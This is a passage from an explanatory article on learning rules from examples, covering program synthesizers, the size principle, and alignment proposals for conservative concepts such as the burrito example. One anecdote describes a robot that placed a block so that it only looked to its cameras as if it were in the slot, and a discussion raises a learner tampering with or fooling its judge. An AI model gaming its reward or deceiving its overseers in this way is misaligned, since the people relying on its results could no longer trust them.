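The search then works much like Popper's until a candidate accepts all the examples. Popper would stop there, but Sippy keeps the candidate and continues. If a later candidate also accepts all the examples, and the rules already kept do not imply it, Sippy adds it and throws out any kept rule that is broader. In the sorted-list example, Sippy keeps the linked-list definition until it reaches the one with `min_set`, which replaces it. Yang and Sergey prove that once Sippy has tried every rule up to a given size, it has found all the narrowest ones that fit the examples. If several remain, Sippy picks the longest,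 assuming it probably contains the most information.

The size limits matter because a longer rule might be even narrower. Sippy starts with very low limits and raises them until some rule fits. It then allows one more variable and two more conditions per clause. If this produces a narrower rule, Sippy adopts it and raises the limits again. Otherwise it stops, so it can miss a narrower rule that needs a larger increase in the limits.

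This search takes a lot of computation. Besides Popper's pruning of candidates that miss an example, Sippy uses facts about computer memory to rule out impossible candidates. For instance, a null pointer leads nowhere, and one field of a node cannot point to two places at once. Without these facts, learning a doubly linked list takes 339 seconds instead of 3, and searches for the more complex structures do not finish within 20 minutes.

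Yang and Sergey report 19 definitions that Sippy produced within a 20-minute limit, usually from two or three snapshots each. Eighteen were correct and one was partly correct. Sippy found each definition in under a minute and spent the remaining time checking for narrower ones. It found the definition for balanced trees in 34 seconds and finished after 458 seconds. Popper with the same memory-based pruning found nine of the 19, and Yang and Sergey list the other ten as impossible for it in principle.

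The list consists mostly of cases that worked, though, so 18 out of 19 is not a success rate. Sippy also failed on several more intricate structures, and Yang and Sergey do not say how many they tried. Their test on existing programs is more informative. They automatically generated snapshots from programs that other researchers had used to test verification tools. Using the definitions that Sippy learned from these snapshots, two of the tools verified eight programs. Yang and Sergey could not run the tool on another six programs, but they found the learned definitions for those programs equivalent to the expected ones.

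The partly correct definition was for a binomial heap, a collection of trees in which the order of siblings follows a different rule at the root. Sippy prefers narrow rules, but it overgeneralised here because it had no condition for "is a root". The narrowest rule it could express covered only the order between nodes and their children.

Sippy can also undergeneralise. If a user wants a rule for linked lists but all the snapshots show sorted ones, Sippy learns a rule for sorted lists. From the same examples, Popper learns a rule for linked lists, which is right for this user but wrong for one who wants sorted lists. Sippy's error is easier to fix because one unsorted list, given as a positive example, would correct it, while correcting Popper's requires a negative example.

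### When a richer language makes things worse

A larger vocabulary, which the binomial heap might seem to call for, has drawbacks that Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured in *Overfitting in Synthesis*. They studied synthesizers that work with a checker and a logical specification of what the program should do. The synthesizer starts with no examples. In each round, it proposes a program that fits the examples it has so far, and the checker either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which the synthesizer adds to its examples.

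Padhi and colleagues ran five leading tools on 180 tasks with each of six grammars, allowing 30 minutes per run. Each task was to find a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time a program goes round a loop and that helps to prove the program correct. The smallest grammar, Equalities, allowed only equality comparisons between quantities. The others successively added inequalities, addition and subtraction, multiplication by constants, multiplication of variables and finally arbitrary integer arithmetic.

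Richer grammars let the tools solve some new tasks, but every tool also failed on some tasks it had solved with a smaller grammar. CVC4 failed on 21 such tasks when the grammar included multiplication by constants, and LoopInvGen failed on 10 when the grammar included multiplication of variables.

A larger grammar takes longer to search and also contains more wrong rules that fit the examples. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues counted LoopInvGen's rounds, since each wrong candidate adds a round. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same task, and the larger grammar did worse in 65% of them. The number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of those cases, which suggests the larger search was the cause, and rose in 27%, which suggests overfitting. These figures leave out failed runs, so they don't show how often overfitting made a tool fail.

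On one task, the number of rounds rose steeply:

| Grammar | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities | no solution | – |
| Intervals (adds inequalities) | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons (adds addition and subtraction) | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra (adds multiplication by constants) | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials (adds multiplication of variables) | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano (arbitrary integer arithmetic) | 88 | 68.0 s |

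LoopInvGen found the same invariant with Polyhedra and Peano. With Peano, however, it first generated more complicated expressions, with terms such as x²y > 1, that fitted the examples it had so far but were unlikely to generalise.

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of rules in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Adding to the grammar cannot reduce this number, because the larger grammar still contains all of those rules.

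They also prove a limit that applies to every learner of this kind. Suppose there are four possible inputs and each output is yes or no, which makes 16 possible functions. A learner that makes no random choices and may see at most one counterexample has nine possible histories. Either it sees no counterexample, or it sees one of the eight input-output pairs. Each history leads to one final answer, so if the grammar can express ten functions, there is at least one that the learner never returns, however helpful the counterexample. With |X| inputs, |Y| outputs and at most *m* counterexamples, the number of histories is

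Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!

and the same argument applies to any grammar that can express more functions than this.

Padhi and colleagues' remedy is to run the same tool on several grammars in parallel, from the smallest up to the one the user chose, and take the first answer that passes the checker. Failures then tended to fall as the grammar became richer. Running six copies takes a lot of computation, so they also devised "hybrid enumeration", which interleaves the grammars in a single search and never tries the same expression twice. LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 tasks from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the competition's winner, a specially tuned version of LoopInvGen, solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

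All of this relies on the checker. For LoopInvGen, a wrong candidate means one more round, but a spreadsheet user has no checker and may get the wrong program. Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting does not apply to synthesis from examples alone, where any program that fits the examples counts as a solution. But they cite Inala and Singh, who found that trying successively richer grammars also helps in that setting, because the synthesizer then needs far fewer examples to find a program that generalises well.

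### Conservative concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that a learner should combine the two preferences by looking for a rule that is simple and also accepts as few cases as possible. Arbital was a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others discussed AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are positive examples and 4, 14 and 28 are negative ones. Arbital compares four rules that fit:

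| Rule | Numbers accepted | Arbital's description |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | slightly more complicated, even more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | conservative but not simple |

The negative examples are all even, so they don't separate these rules. Arbital does not specify how much complexity a learner should accept in exchange for a narrower rule. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* doubted that the list of four numbers is more complex than the rule about primes, since the learner may first have to define primes.

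In the main example, an AI system sees five burritos and five other objects, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it has no reason to add "not poisonous" unless one of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito. An example with botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin, and examples of both might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative learner would make something very similar to the five burritos it saw, none of which was poisonous, so nobody would have to list every poison. A comment on *Communicating concepts in value learning* argues that even millions of labelled burritos and non-burritos would probably not be enough for a system with superhuman engineering ability, because they could not cover most of what it might build.

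Arbital specifies that the rule should apply to the burritos themselves, not to images of them. One commenter recalls a conversation with Chelsea Finn about a robot that had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot. The robot then positioned the block so that it only looked to its cameras as if it was in the slot. The commenter thought adding data about the robot's joint positions had fixed the problem.

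Another commenter asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. This is the same problem as the zero in Popper's score. A penalty applies only to mistakes on the learner's negative examples, so if none of the five non-burritos contains ricin, the learner isn't penalised for accepting a burrito that does.

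Arbital does not present conservatism as a complete solution. A system that searches hard enough for the best case inside a narrow boundary might still find a dangerous one.

### Measuring how unnatural a burrito is

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor replaces the boundary with a probability distribution. An idealised learner studies ordinary burritos and forms a distribution *b* over possible arrangements of atoms. The machine that makes the burritos can produce only some of these arrangements, the feasible set F. The obvious method is to sample from *b* restricted to F, but this could be dangerous if F contains only strange burritos. Taylor measures the danger in "bits of unnaturalness":

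u = −log₂ P_b(F)

u is 3 bits if one in eight burritos drawn from *b* is feasible, and about 20 bits if one in a million is.

For any other distribution *q* that the system might sample from, u is the largest value of log₂(q(B)/b(B)) over all burritos B. This means that q(B) ≤ 2ᵘ b(B) for every B. If c(B) is the harm done by burrito B, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(B) and adding up over all burritos gives

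E_q[c] ≤ 2ᵘ E_b[c].

At 3 bits, the expected harm is at most eight times that of burritos drawn from *b*. This bound holds for any measure of harm, so it doesn't require a definition of poison.

Taylor lists several problems. Any new way of making burritos produces arrangements that were improbable before, so the system might be unable to do anything new, even something harmless. A single burrito could also change the course of history in ways that are about as likely to be good as bad, and one bit of unnaturalness is enough to rule out the good ones. A hundred independent burritos with one bit each have 100 bits in total, which makes the bound for the whole batch useless.

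Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, objected that the examples might be biased. He imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain, so that all the training burritos are unusually radioactive. By the time the system makes its own, the radiation has faded. No feasible burrito matches *b*, so the unnaturalness is infinite. Some training burritos also contained bits of tin foil, so *b* allows some metal. Suppose the system then becomes able to fill its burritos with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon, which would restore the expected level of radioactivity. Adding these burritos to the feasible set makes it less unnatural by Taylor's measure.

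Taylor replied that burritos full of machines would surely be very unnatural too. Armstrong agreed, but said that *b* ruled out every normal burrito but not those full of machines. He conceded that he might have chosen a better example. Taylor's idealised learner never gives a burrito a probability of exactly zero, so its figure for normal burritos would be very large but finite.

The high radioactivity is an accidental feature of the examples, like the 419°C in Plotkin's clauses. A system that only classifies burritos will reject some good ones if it keeps such a feature in its rule. A system that makes burritos may do strange things to reproduce the feature. Armstrong's objection is therefore strongest against using unnaturalness to choose between options, because the burritos with machines in them could then be chosen. It is weaker against a fixed limit on unnaturalness, which would probably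 reject both kinds and leave the user without a burrito.

### Whether a learner needs a special rule for caution

Christiano (2016) argued in a comment on Arbital that conservatism might not need a separate mechanism. He felt hopeless about relying on a system to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases in the way we intend. But he also considered the case where a burrito is whatever some process that we can actually run would identify as a burrito, given enough time. In that case, a learner that can acquire the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by making things that definitely are burritos. Ordinary training would then produce the caution that the Arbital proposal would have added by hand.

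Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed that the system could not tamper with the judge or fool it with a poison its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If it checked only 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as many resources to check each one as the system had used to make it. But he did not think simply asking the judge would be enough, and he called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

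Another commenter on Arbital suggested making whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than whatever is most burrito-like. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be equivalent to conservatism. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the system might remove every trace of staleness and keep going in that direction until people would no longer recognise the result as a burrito.

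Christiano's judge supplies negative examples, so a learner with a good judge has much less need to prefer narrow rules. Without one, the preference is still useful because further positive examples can usually correct its mistakes. But it does not identify which shared features of the examples matter, and the learner still cannot add conditions that its language lacks. Arbital's more modest suggestion holds up best against these objections. The system would flag any case or step outside the narrow boundary and ask the user about it before acting. An accidental feature such as carbon-14 would then lead to an unnecessary question, although the user would still have to recognise a bad plan when asked.

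## What the choice of examples tells the learner

In the synthesizers described so far, an example only eliminates the rules that get it wrong. A learner can infer more from the same examples if it also knows how the user chose them. Suppose a user gives 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four are even, but they are also powers of two, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the user had only even numbers in mind. The learner can treat that coincidence as evidence against the rule "even numbers".

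### The size principle

Suppose someone draws n examples independently and at random from the k cases that a rule accepts. Each case has a 1/k chance of being drawn, so any particular series of examples has probability (1/k)ⁿ. A series that includes a case the rule rejects has probability zero. Among the rules that accept every example, the one that accepts the fewest cases makes the examples most probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*.

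Here is how it works for whole numbers up to 100:

| Examples | Probability under "powers of two from 2 to 64" (6 members) | Probability under "even numbers" (50 members) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/6 | 1/50 | 8 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 1/36 | 1/2,500 | 69 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 1/216 | 1/125,000 | 579 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/1,296 | 1/6,250,000 | about 4,800 to 1 |

By Bayes' theorem, the learner multiplies this ratio by its prior odds for the two rules. If "even numbers" started out ten times as likely as "powers of two", the odds after four examples are still about 480 to 1 in favour of "powers of two".

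Positive examples can therefore count against a rule that is too broad, even though they can never contradict it.

The size principle still needs prior probabilities, though. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only the four numbers in the examples, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Tenenbaum mentions such rules as logically possible but psychologically implausible. Unless the learner assigns them low prior probabilities, it will choose a rule that only lists its examples.

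The calculation also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone picks four numbers between 1 and 100 without regard to the rule and then labels each one. The probability of picking 16, 8, 2 and 64 in that order is (1/100)⁴ whichever rule is correct, and both rules accept all four. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and the learner's prior odds don't change.

Psychologists use "strong sampling" to mean drawing examples only from cases that satisfy the rule, and "weak sampling" to mean choosing cases independently of the rule and then labelling whether each satisfies it. If someone picks numbers independently of the rule until four satisfy it, and shows the learner only those four, this is also strong sampling. The same four numbers can come from either procedure, so the learner cannot tell from the numbers alone which procedure produced them.

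When a user fills in the first few rows of a spreadsheet column, the choice of examples is closer to weak sampling, because the inputs were already there. The size principle also helps little when the intended rule is a function. "Sort" and "reverse" each give one output for every input, so over any finite set of inputs they accept the same number of input-output pairs. The two examples that did not distinguish them, [3,2,1] and [5,4], are therefore equally probable under both.

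### How people generalise from random examples

Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. He told eight subjects that a computer program accepted certain numbers under 100, showed them one or four random numbers it accepted, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only 16, the subjects gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled 16 in some way, so they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple mathematical rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, and the ratings fell below 0.5 for numbers more than two or three outside the examples' range.

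He compared these ratings with a model that considers 5,083 possible rules. The rules are 33 mathematical properties, such as "odd" and "multiple of ten", and every interval of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. The model uses the size principle to calculate the probability of each rule. It then estimates the probability that the program will accept a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that accept that number, rather than picking one rule.

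The table compares the model with two simpler versions. R² measures how closely the predictions match the subjects' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Size principle, averaging over all consistent rules | 0.91 |
| Averaging without the size principle | 0.74 |
| Always the smallest consistent rule | 0.47 |

The version without the size principle does well after one example, but its confidence does not grow as examples accumulate. The version that always picks the smallest rule is the narrowest-rule policy of the previous section. It matches people's judgements about 16, 8, 2 and 64 but generalises too little in the other cases. Given 16 alone, it would pick the rule that accepts only 16.

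An experiment with photographs and an invented word gave similar results. After one labelled picture, people generalised the word by similarity. After three pictures of dalmatians, they mostly applied it only to dalmatians, and after pictures of three different dogs, they mostly applied it to dogs in general. They narrowed the meaning so quickly because "dogs" has far fewer members than the next broader category. When the possible rules were rectangles, many of which are almost the same size, people needed about 50 examples to converge on the narrowest.

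Tenenbaum told his subjects in the number game that the examples were random, so the experiment shows that people can use this information, but it doesn't show that they assume it without being told. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when they know that the examples come from the rule's own members, though still not consistently.

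Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, argue that a sensible learner will often assume something between strong and weak sampling. In their example, someone learning how strong beer is first encounters two bottles of Victoria Bitter, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that beer always contains between 4% and 5%. But two of the four are the same beer and all of them are Australian, so the learner should not be too surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

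Their model assumes that each example has a probability θ of being a real draw from the rule's members, and otherwise tells the learner nothing about the rule's size. If there are N possible cases and the rule accepts k of them, the probability of an example that fits the rule is

(1 − θ)/N + θ/k.

In the number game, the advantage of "powers of two" over "even numbers" after four examples depends heavily on θ:

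| θ | Advantage after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|
| 1 (strong sampling) | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 30 to 1 |
| 0 (weak sampling) | none |

Even a learner that trusts only one example in ten gets a useful preference for the smaller rule. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people's judgements fitted some mixture of the two assumptions. The mixture varied widely from person to person, so synthesizer designers have no single human default to copy.

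### Trading a rule's length against its generality

Many candidate rules accept infinitely many cases, so k can't be counted. Muggleton's 1996 paper on learning logic programs, *Learning from Positive Data*, replaces the count with a probability. The generality of a rule H, g(H), is the probability that H accepts a case drawn from some background distribution over all cases. The size of the rule, sz(H), is −ln of its prior probability, so a lower prior means a larger size. In practice, long rules usually get lower priors, so size roughly means length.

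If the examples are *m* random draws from the background distribution, restricted to the cases the intended rule accepts, then the most probable consistent rule is the one with the lowest value of

sz(H) + m ln g(H).

The first term favours short rules and the second favours narrow ones. Arbital's proposal for conservative concepts left open how much extra complexity a learner should accept to get a narrower rule. In Muggleton's formula, this depends on the number of examples, *m*. As *m* grows, a rule's generality matters more relative to its size.

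This is enough to correct Popper's mistake of returning "linked lists" however many sorted lists it is given. Suppose the learner initially treats "sorted lists" as 20 times less probable than "linked lists" because of the extra condition, and every snapshot shows a list of three different values. Only one of the six possible orders of three values is sorted, so each sorted list multiplies the odds in favour of "sorted lists" by six. After one example, "linked lists" still leads by about 3 to 1. After two, "sorted lists" leads by 1.8 to 1, and after three by about 11 to 1.

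Muggleton proves that a learner of this kind has an expected error of at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m after *m* positive examples. For a comparable learner that gets both positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. These bounds are 11.5% and 10.7% with 100 examples, and 1.6% and 1.5% with 1,000. They suggest that negative examples are less important here than in Gold's setting, although we can't determine from upper bounds which learner does better in practice.

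The rules in Muggleton's theorem include every finite set of cases. In Gold's model, no learner could learn such a class from positive examples if it also included an infinite set. Muggleton instead assumes random examples and bounds the average error. A teacher draws the intended rule from the same prior that the learner uses, and the bound averages over those draws, so it guarantees nothing for a user whose rule has a very low prior probability. The theorem also assumes that no rule accepts more than half of all cases (measured by the background distribution), and that the learner knows both this distribution and the prior. Muggleton calls the assumption about the prior the more worrying one.

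He put the formula into a synthesizer called Progol4.2. Progol4.2 cannot calculate a rule's generality exactly, so it generates random cases of the right type and counts how many the rule accepts. For chess, it generates moves by combining pieces and squares. If half the user's examples involve the queen, about half the generated moves will too. The cases are unlabelled, but a rule that accepts a large share of them has a high generality and gets a worse score, so they help prevent overgeneralisation, as negative examples would.

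Muggleton tested Progol4.2 on classifying animals, recognising illegal chess positions with two kings and a rook, and parsing simple English sentences. He used up to 1,280 training examples and checked each result on 10,000 others. For animals and sentences, Progol needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy with only positive examples than with a mixture of positive and negative ones. For chess, the mixture was better. Accuracy stayed above the theoretical minimum throughout.

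Muggleton generated the examples at random, as the theory requires, so the conditions were favourable. Even so, accuracy on the animals did not rise steadily. He traced the dips to large swings in the number of cases that the learned rules wrongly accepted. As the number of examples grows, the formula allows longer sets of clauses, and adding clauses can make a program accept more cases.

### Learning from a single example

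In a later paper, Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, asks how people solve puzzles such as "*alice* is to *ECILA* as *bert* is to what?" Most would say *TREB*, although "always answer *ECILA*" also fits the example. With *m* = 1, the quantity to minimise is sz(H) + ln g(H), and he gives the bound

expected error ≤ 4.66 × g(T),

where T is the intended rule. If T accepts at most one case in a hundred, the expected error is below 5%. Reversing a word and putting it in capitals easily meets this condition, because hardly any pair of random words fits the pattern.

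He built a synthesizer, DeepLog, that looks for programs with few clauses and tries specific programs before general ones. It has a library of 62 basic operations, which he accumulated while working on 57 different problems. He reports the programs that it found from one example each:

| Example | Program learned | Generality | Minimum expected accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string *abcdefcdefgh* | *ab*, then *cdef* any number of times, then *gh* | 1/1080 | 99.57% | 0.7 s |
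| One route from the 16th floor of a building to the exit | A route to the exit from three starting positions on any floor | 1/1079 | 99.57% | 4.3 s |
| *alice* → *ECILA* | Reverse the word and put it in capitals | 1/7740 | 99.94% | 0.9 s |

The table lists the accuracies that the bound guarantees, and DeepLog's measured accuracy was consistent with them. However, if a rule accepts only one case in 1,080, a program that rejects everything is right 99.91% of the time, which is better than the guaranteed 99.57%. The lecture slides for Muggleton (2024), *Hypothesising an Algorithm from One Example*, acknowledge that the expected accuracy is below the default. The programs DeepLog learned are better evidence that it can generalise than these percentages are.

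The 2023 paper's bound also omits a condition that matters for overgeneralisation. It is stated in terms of the intended rule's generality alone, but the 1996 proof limits the generality of every rule in the learner's hypothesis space. Suppose the intended rule accepts one case in 1,000, while a broader rule accepts half of all cases and is initially 1,000 times as probable. One example favours the intended rule by 500 to 1, so the broader rule is still twice as probable. A learner that picks the broader rule will be wrong about nearly half of all cases, although the formula gives an error below 0.5%. The guarantee therefore holds only if the hypothesis space contains no broad rules of this kind.

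A single example also doesn't show how far the user wanted DeepLog to generalise. The string *abcdefcdefgh* contains *cdef* twice. A user who wanted exactly two repetitions would have given the same example, and DeepLog's program would be too broad.

### Assuming a helpful teacher

People who want to teach a rule usually pick examples they think will help, rather than drawing them at random. Ouyang's slides about work in progress, *Valid programming with pragmatic program synthesis*, distinguish a literal synthesizer, which looks for programs that satisfy the examples, from a pragmatic one, which looks for programs that would lead a person to produce those examples.

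The idea comes from the study of conversation. Ouyang imagines three faces, two of which have glasses, and a speaker who refers to "the one with glasses". A literal listener would give each of those two faces a probability of 0.5. A pragmatic listener might give them 0.9 and 0.1, because a speaker who meant the less likely face would probably have mentioned some other feature.

The same reasoning works for rules. Suppose the only possible examples are the strings "a", "aa" and "aaa", and the three possible rules, "at least one *a*", "at least two" and "at least three", are equally probable at first. The teacher gives one positive example, and the calculation has three steps.

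1. A literal learner divides its belief equally among the consistent rules. After "a", it is certain of "at least one". After "aa", it gives "at least one" and "at least two" a probability of 1/2 each, and after "aaa" it gives all three rules 1/3.
2. A helpful teacher chooses each example with a probability proportional to the literal learner's resulting belief in the intended rule. A teacher who means "at least one" weights the three strings 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and so chooses "aaa" with a probability of 2/11. A teacher who means "at least two" can use only "aa" or "aaa", and chooses "aaa" with a probability of 2/5. One who means "at least three" has to choose "aaa".
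3. A pragmatic learner that receives "aaa" compares 2/11, 2/5 and 1, and divides its belief among the rules in those proportions.

This is what a learner would believe after "aaa" under each assumption about the teacher:

| Rule | Literal reading | Random draw from the rule's members | Helpful teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one *a* | 33.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| At least two | 33.3% | 27.3% | 25.3% |
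| At least three | 33.3% | 54.5% | 63.2% |

The size principle already favours the narrowest rule here. Assuming a helpful teacher strengthens that preference, because a teacher with a broader rule in mind could have chosen better examples. But if a user who means "at least one *a*" types "aaa" without much thought, the pragmatic learner assigns the intended rule a probability of only 11.5%, about a third of what the literal learner assigns.

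Assuming that the teacher chooses helpful examples doesn't resolve every ambiguity. If "sort" and "reverse" are the only candidates, a descending list is an equally poor example of either because both rules give the same output, so a learner that receives one has no reason to prefer either rule.

Pu and colleagues' *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020) applied this calculation to a synthesizer for patterns on a small grid. In their user study, people communicated more effectively with the pragmatic synthesizer than with a literal one. The full calculation compares every rule with every set of examples the teacher might have given, which is easy for three rules but takes a great deal of computation for a large space of programs.

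A pragmatic synthesizer needs an accurate model of how people choose examples. Ouyang asked online workers, most of whom had little or no programming experience, to give examples of text patterns such as American postal codes. They gave between one and eleven examples each, split fairly evenly between positive and negative. The examples tended to come in related pairs, such as the valid postal code 12521 and the near miss 125219. This suggests that people do sometimes give informative negative examples, at least when the task invites them and the pattern is familiar.

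### What happens with examples from real people

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples people naturally give are good enough. They recruited 39 participants, 25 of whom had a background in computer science. Each participant read plain descriptions of six operations on lists and gave up to ten examples of each. The researchers asked participants to give as few examples as they thought necessary to teach the concept to a computer, starting with the most informative.

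Hocquette and colleagues gave each person's examples to five synthesizers. Three of these, Popper, Metagol and Aleph, learn logic programs. The fourth, HL, is a Bayesian system designed to resemble human learning, and the fifth is a language model for code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, in a version with 16 billion parameters. Each learned program then faced 2,000 test cases, on which guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average accuracy of the best of the five programs for each participant:

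| Concept | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Last element of a list | 89% | 93% |
| Length of a list | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first *k* elements | 92% | 66% |
| Is the list in ascending order? | 85% | 74% |

Most sets of examples led to an accuracy of either 100% or 50%, so an average of 79% mostly reflects a mix of complete successes and complete failures. For "Is the list in ascending order?", only three of the 25 participants with a computer science background, and none of the 14 without one, gave examples from which any system learned the concept perfectly.

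A program synthesis researcher who knew how the systems worked also wrote a set of examples for each concept, and from these at least one system reached 100% on all six. This shows that sufficient examples exist. One expert's results can't establish why the expert did better, although Hocquette and colleagues suggest that knowing how the learner works may matter more than knowing the concept. A background in computer science made no significant difference to any of the six results.

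Some participants misunderstood the task or made slips, such as one who gave examples of keeping the first *k* elements instead of removing them. When Hocquette and colleagues left out all the incorrect examples, the average for removing the first *k* elements rose from 92% to 99% in the group without a computer science background, but only from 66% to 69% in the other group. The average for "ascending order" did not improve in either group. Most of the failures therefore came from correct examples that also fitted a wrong rule.

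One participant illustrated "last element" with two four-element lists, and a synthesizer learned "fourth element". With operations for taking the first element of a list and for removing it, "fourth element" is a simple program that removes the first element three times and returns the next one. "Last element" has to work for lists of any length, so it needs recursion, in which the program calls itself on the rest of the list.

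The expert needed only one example, a list of six elements, to teach "last element". "Sixth element" also fits that example, but it requires more steps than "fourth element", and Hocquette and colleagues report that it is more complex to express than "last element". The preference for simple programs led to the wrong rule with two short lists and the right one with a single longer list. The size principle would not have helped with the short lists, because if anything it slightly favours "fourth element", which gives no output for lists of fewer than four elements and so accepts fewer input-output pairs.

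Another participant gave these examples of "ascending order":

- [1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18] is in order
- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] is in order
- [0, 1] is in order
- [3, 1, 12, 2, 7] is not in order

A synthesizer learned from one participant's four examples that a list is in order if its first element is less than 2. This rule fits all four, because the three ordered lists start with 1, 1 and 0 and the unordered one starts with 3. The negative example differs from the positive ones in too many ways, so it doesn't eliminate the rule, as a near miss such as [1, 2, 3, 5, 4] would have. The near miss would also have eliminated a rule that a system learned from another participant's examples, that a list is in order if its second element is at least as large as its first.

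We can also apply the size principle to the three ordered lists. Suppose that each list's length is fixed first, and the list is then drawn at random from all those of that length that satisfy the rule, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. About 2% of lists start with 0 or 1, whatever their length. Only 0.16% of six-element lists are in ascending order, so the first example favours the intended rule by about 12 to 1. The second favours it by about 2 to 1. But half of all two-element lists are in order, so [0, 1] favours the wrong rule by about 25 to 1, which makes the overall odds almost exactly even. The participant probably chose [0, 1] because it is the simplest ordered list, but a learner that assumes random draws would count it as strong evidence that ordered lists start with small numbers.

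Other participants' examples had the same weakness. For most concepts, people gave more examples than the expert, but their lists were shorter or contained smaller numbers. The expert taught "largest element" with three lists, of 0, 12 and 14 elements. Participants averaged between six and seven lists, and at least three-quarters of these had fewer than seven elements. In the "ascending order" task, three-quarters of the numbers computer scientists used were below 9. Short lists of small numbers are easy to write, but they contain many accidental patterns.

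Hocquette and colleagues also generated two sets of random examples. In the random-length set, the length of each list was a random number between 0 and 100. In the matched-length set, the lengths followed the same distribution as the participants' lists. With two examples, the computer scientists' lists did significantly worse than both random sets, and the other group's did significantly worse than the random-length set. With ten, the computer scientists' lists still did significantly worse than the matched-length set. They had no disadvantage in length there, so their content must have been part of the problem. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference, so the results support the claim that people's examples are no better than random ones more firmly than the claim that they are generally worse.

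The participants never saw what the systems had learned from their examples. Someone who saw that the program returned the fourth element of a longer list could correct it with one more example, but the study does not measure how much such feedback would help. Interactive methods, in which the user answers a synthesizer's queries, are designed to use this kind of feedback. The instructions also did not mention program synthesis, so participants may have given the kind of examples that would help a person.

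For each set of examples, Hocquette and colleagues took the best result from five systems, judged by accuracy on the test cases. This makes the results look better than they would be in practice, because an ordinary user has no such test cases and usually has only one synthesizer. However, the only language model in the study was a small one from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that an untested system might learn successfully from the same examples.

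## Preferences learned from data: ranking functions and language models

A synthesizer can also learn its order of preference from tasks that people have already solved. Ellis and Gulwani (2017) report in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* that Microsoft refused to ship Excel's Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example. With only one example, the result depends almost entirely on how the synthesizer ranks the programs that fit it.

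### Four readings of one example

Ellis and Gulwani imagine a user who wants to extract the years from a column of bibliographic notes. The user fills in the first row only, so the one example is that "Missing page numbers, 1993" gives "1993". At least four simple rules fit it, and they disagree about the next two rows:

| Rule | "64-67, 1995" | "1992 (1-27)" |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 64 | 1992 |
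| The last number | 1995 | 27 |
| The first number after a comma | 1995 | nothing |
| Always "1993" | 1993 | 1993 |
| What the user wants | 1995 | 1992 |

Filling in the second row rules out "the first number" and "always 1993", and filling in the third rules out the other two rules. The intended rule is something like "the number that looks like a year". A program for it is longer than one for "the first number", so a synthesizer that prefers short programs picks the wrong one.

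Ellis and Gulwani estimate that a real task can leave on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ consistent programs. The choices multiply because a program can build its output from several pieces, each piece can be fixed text or a copy of part of the input, and a program can describe where a copied part begins and ends in many ways. Many of these programs give identical results on the user's column, so the user would see far fewer distinct answers. Even so, no synthesizer could compare the programs one at a time.

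### Ranking programs by what they do

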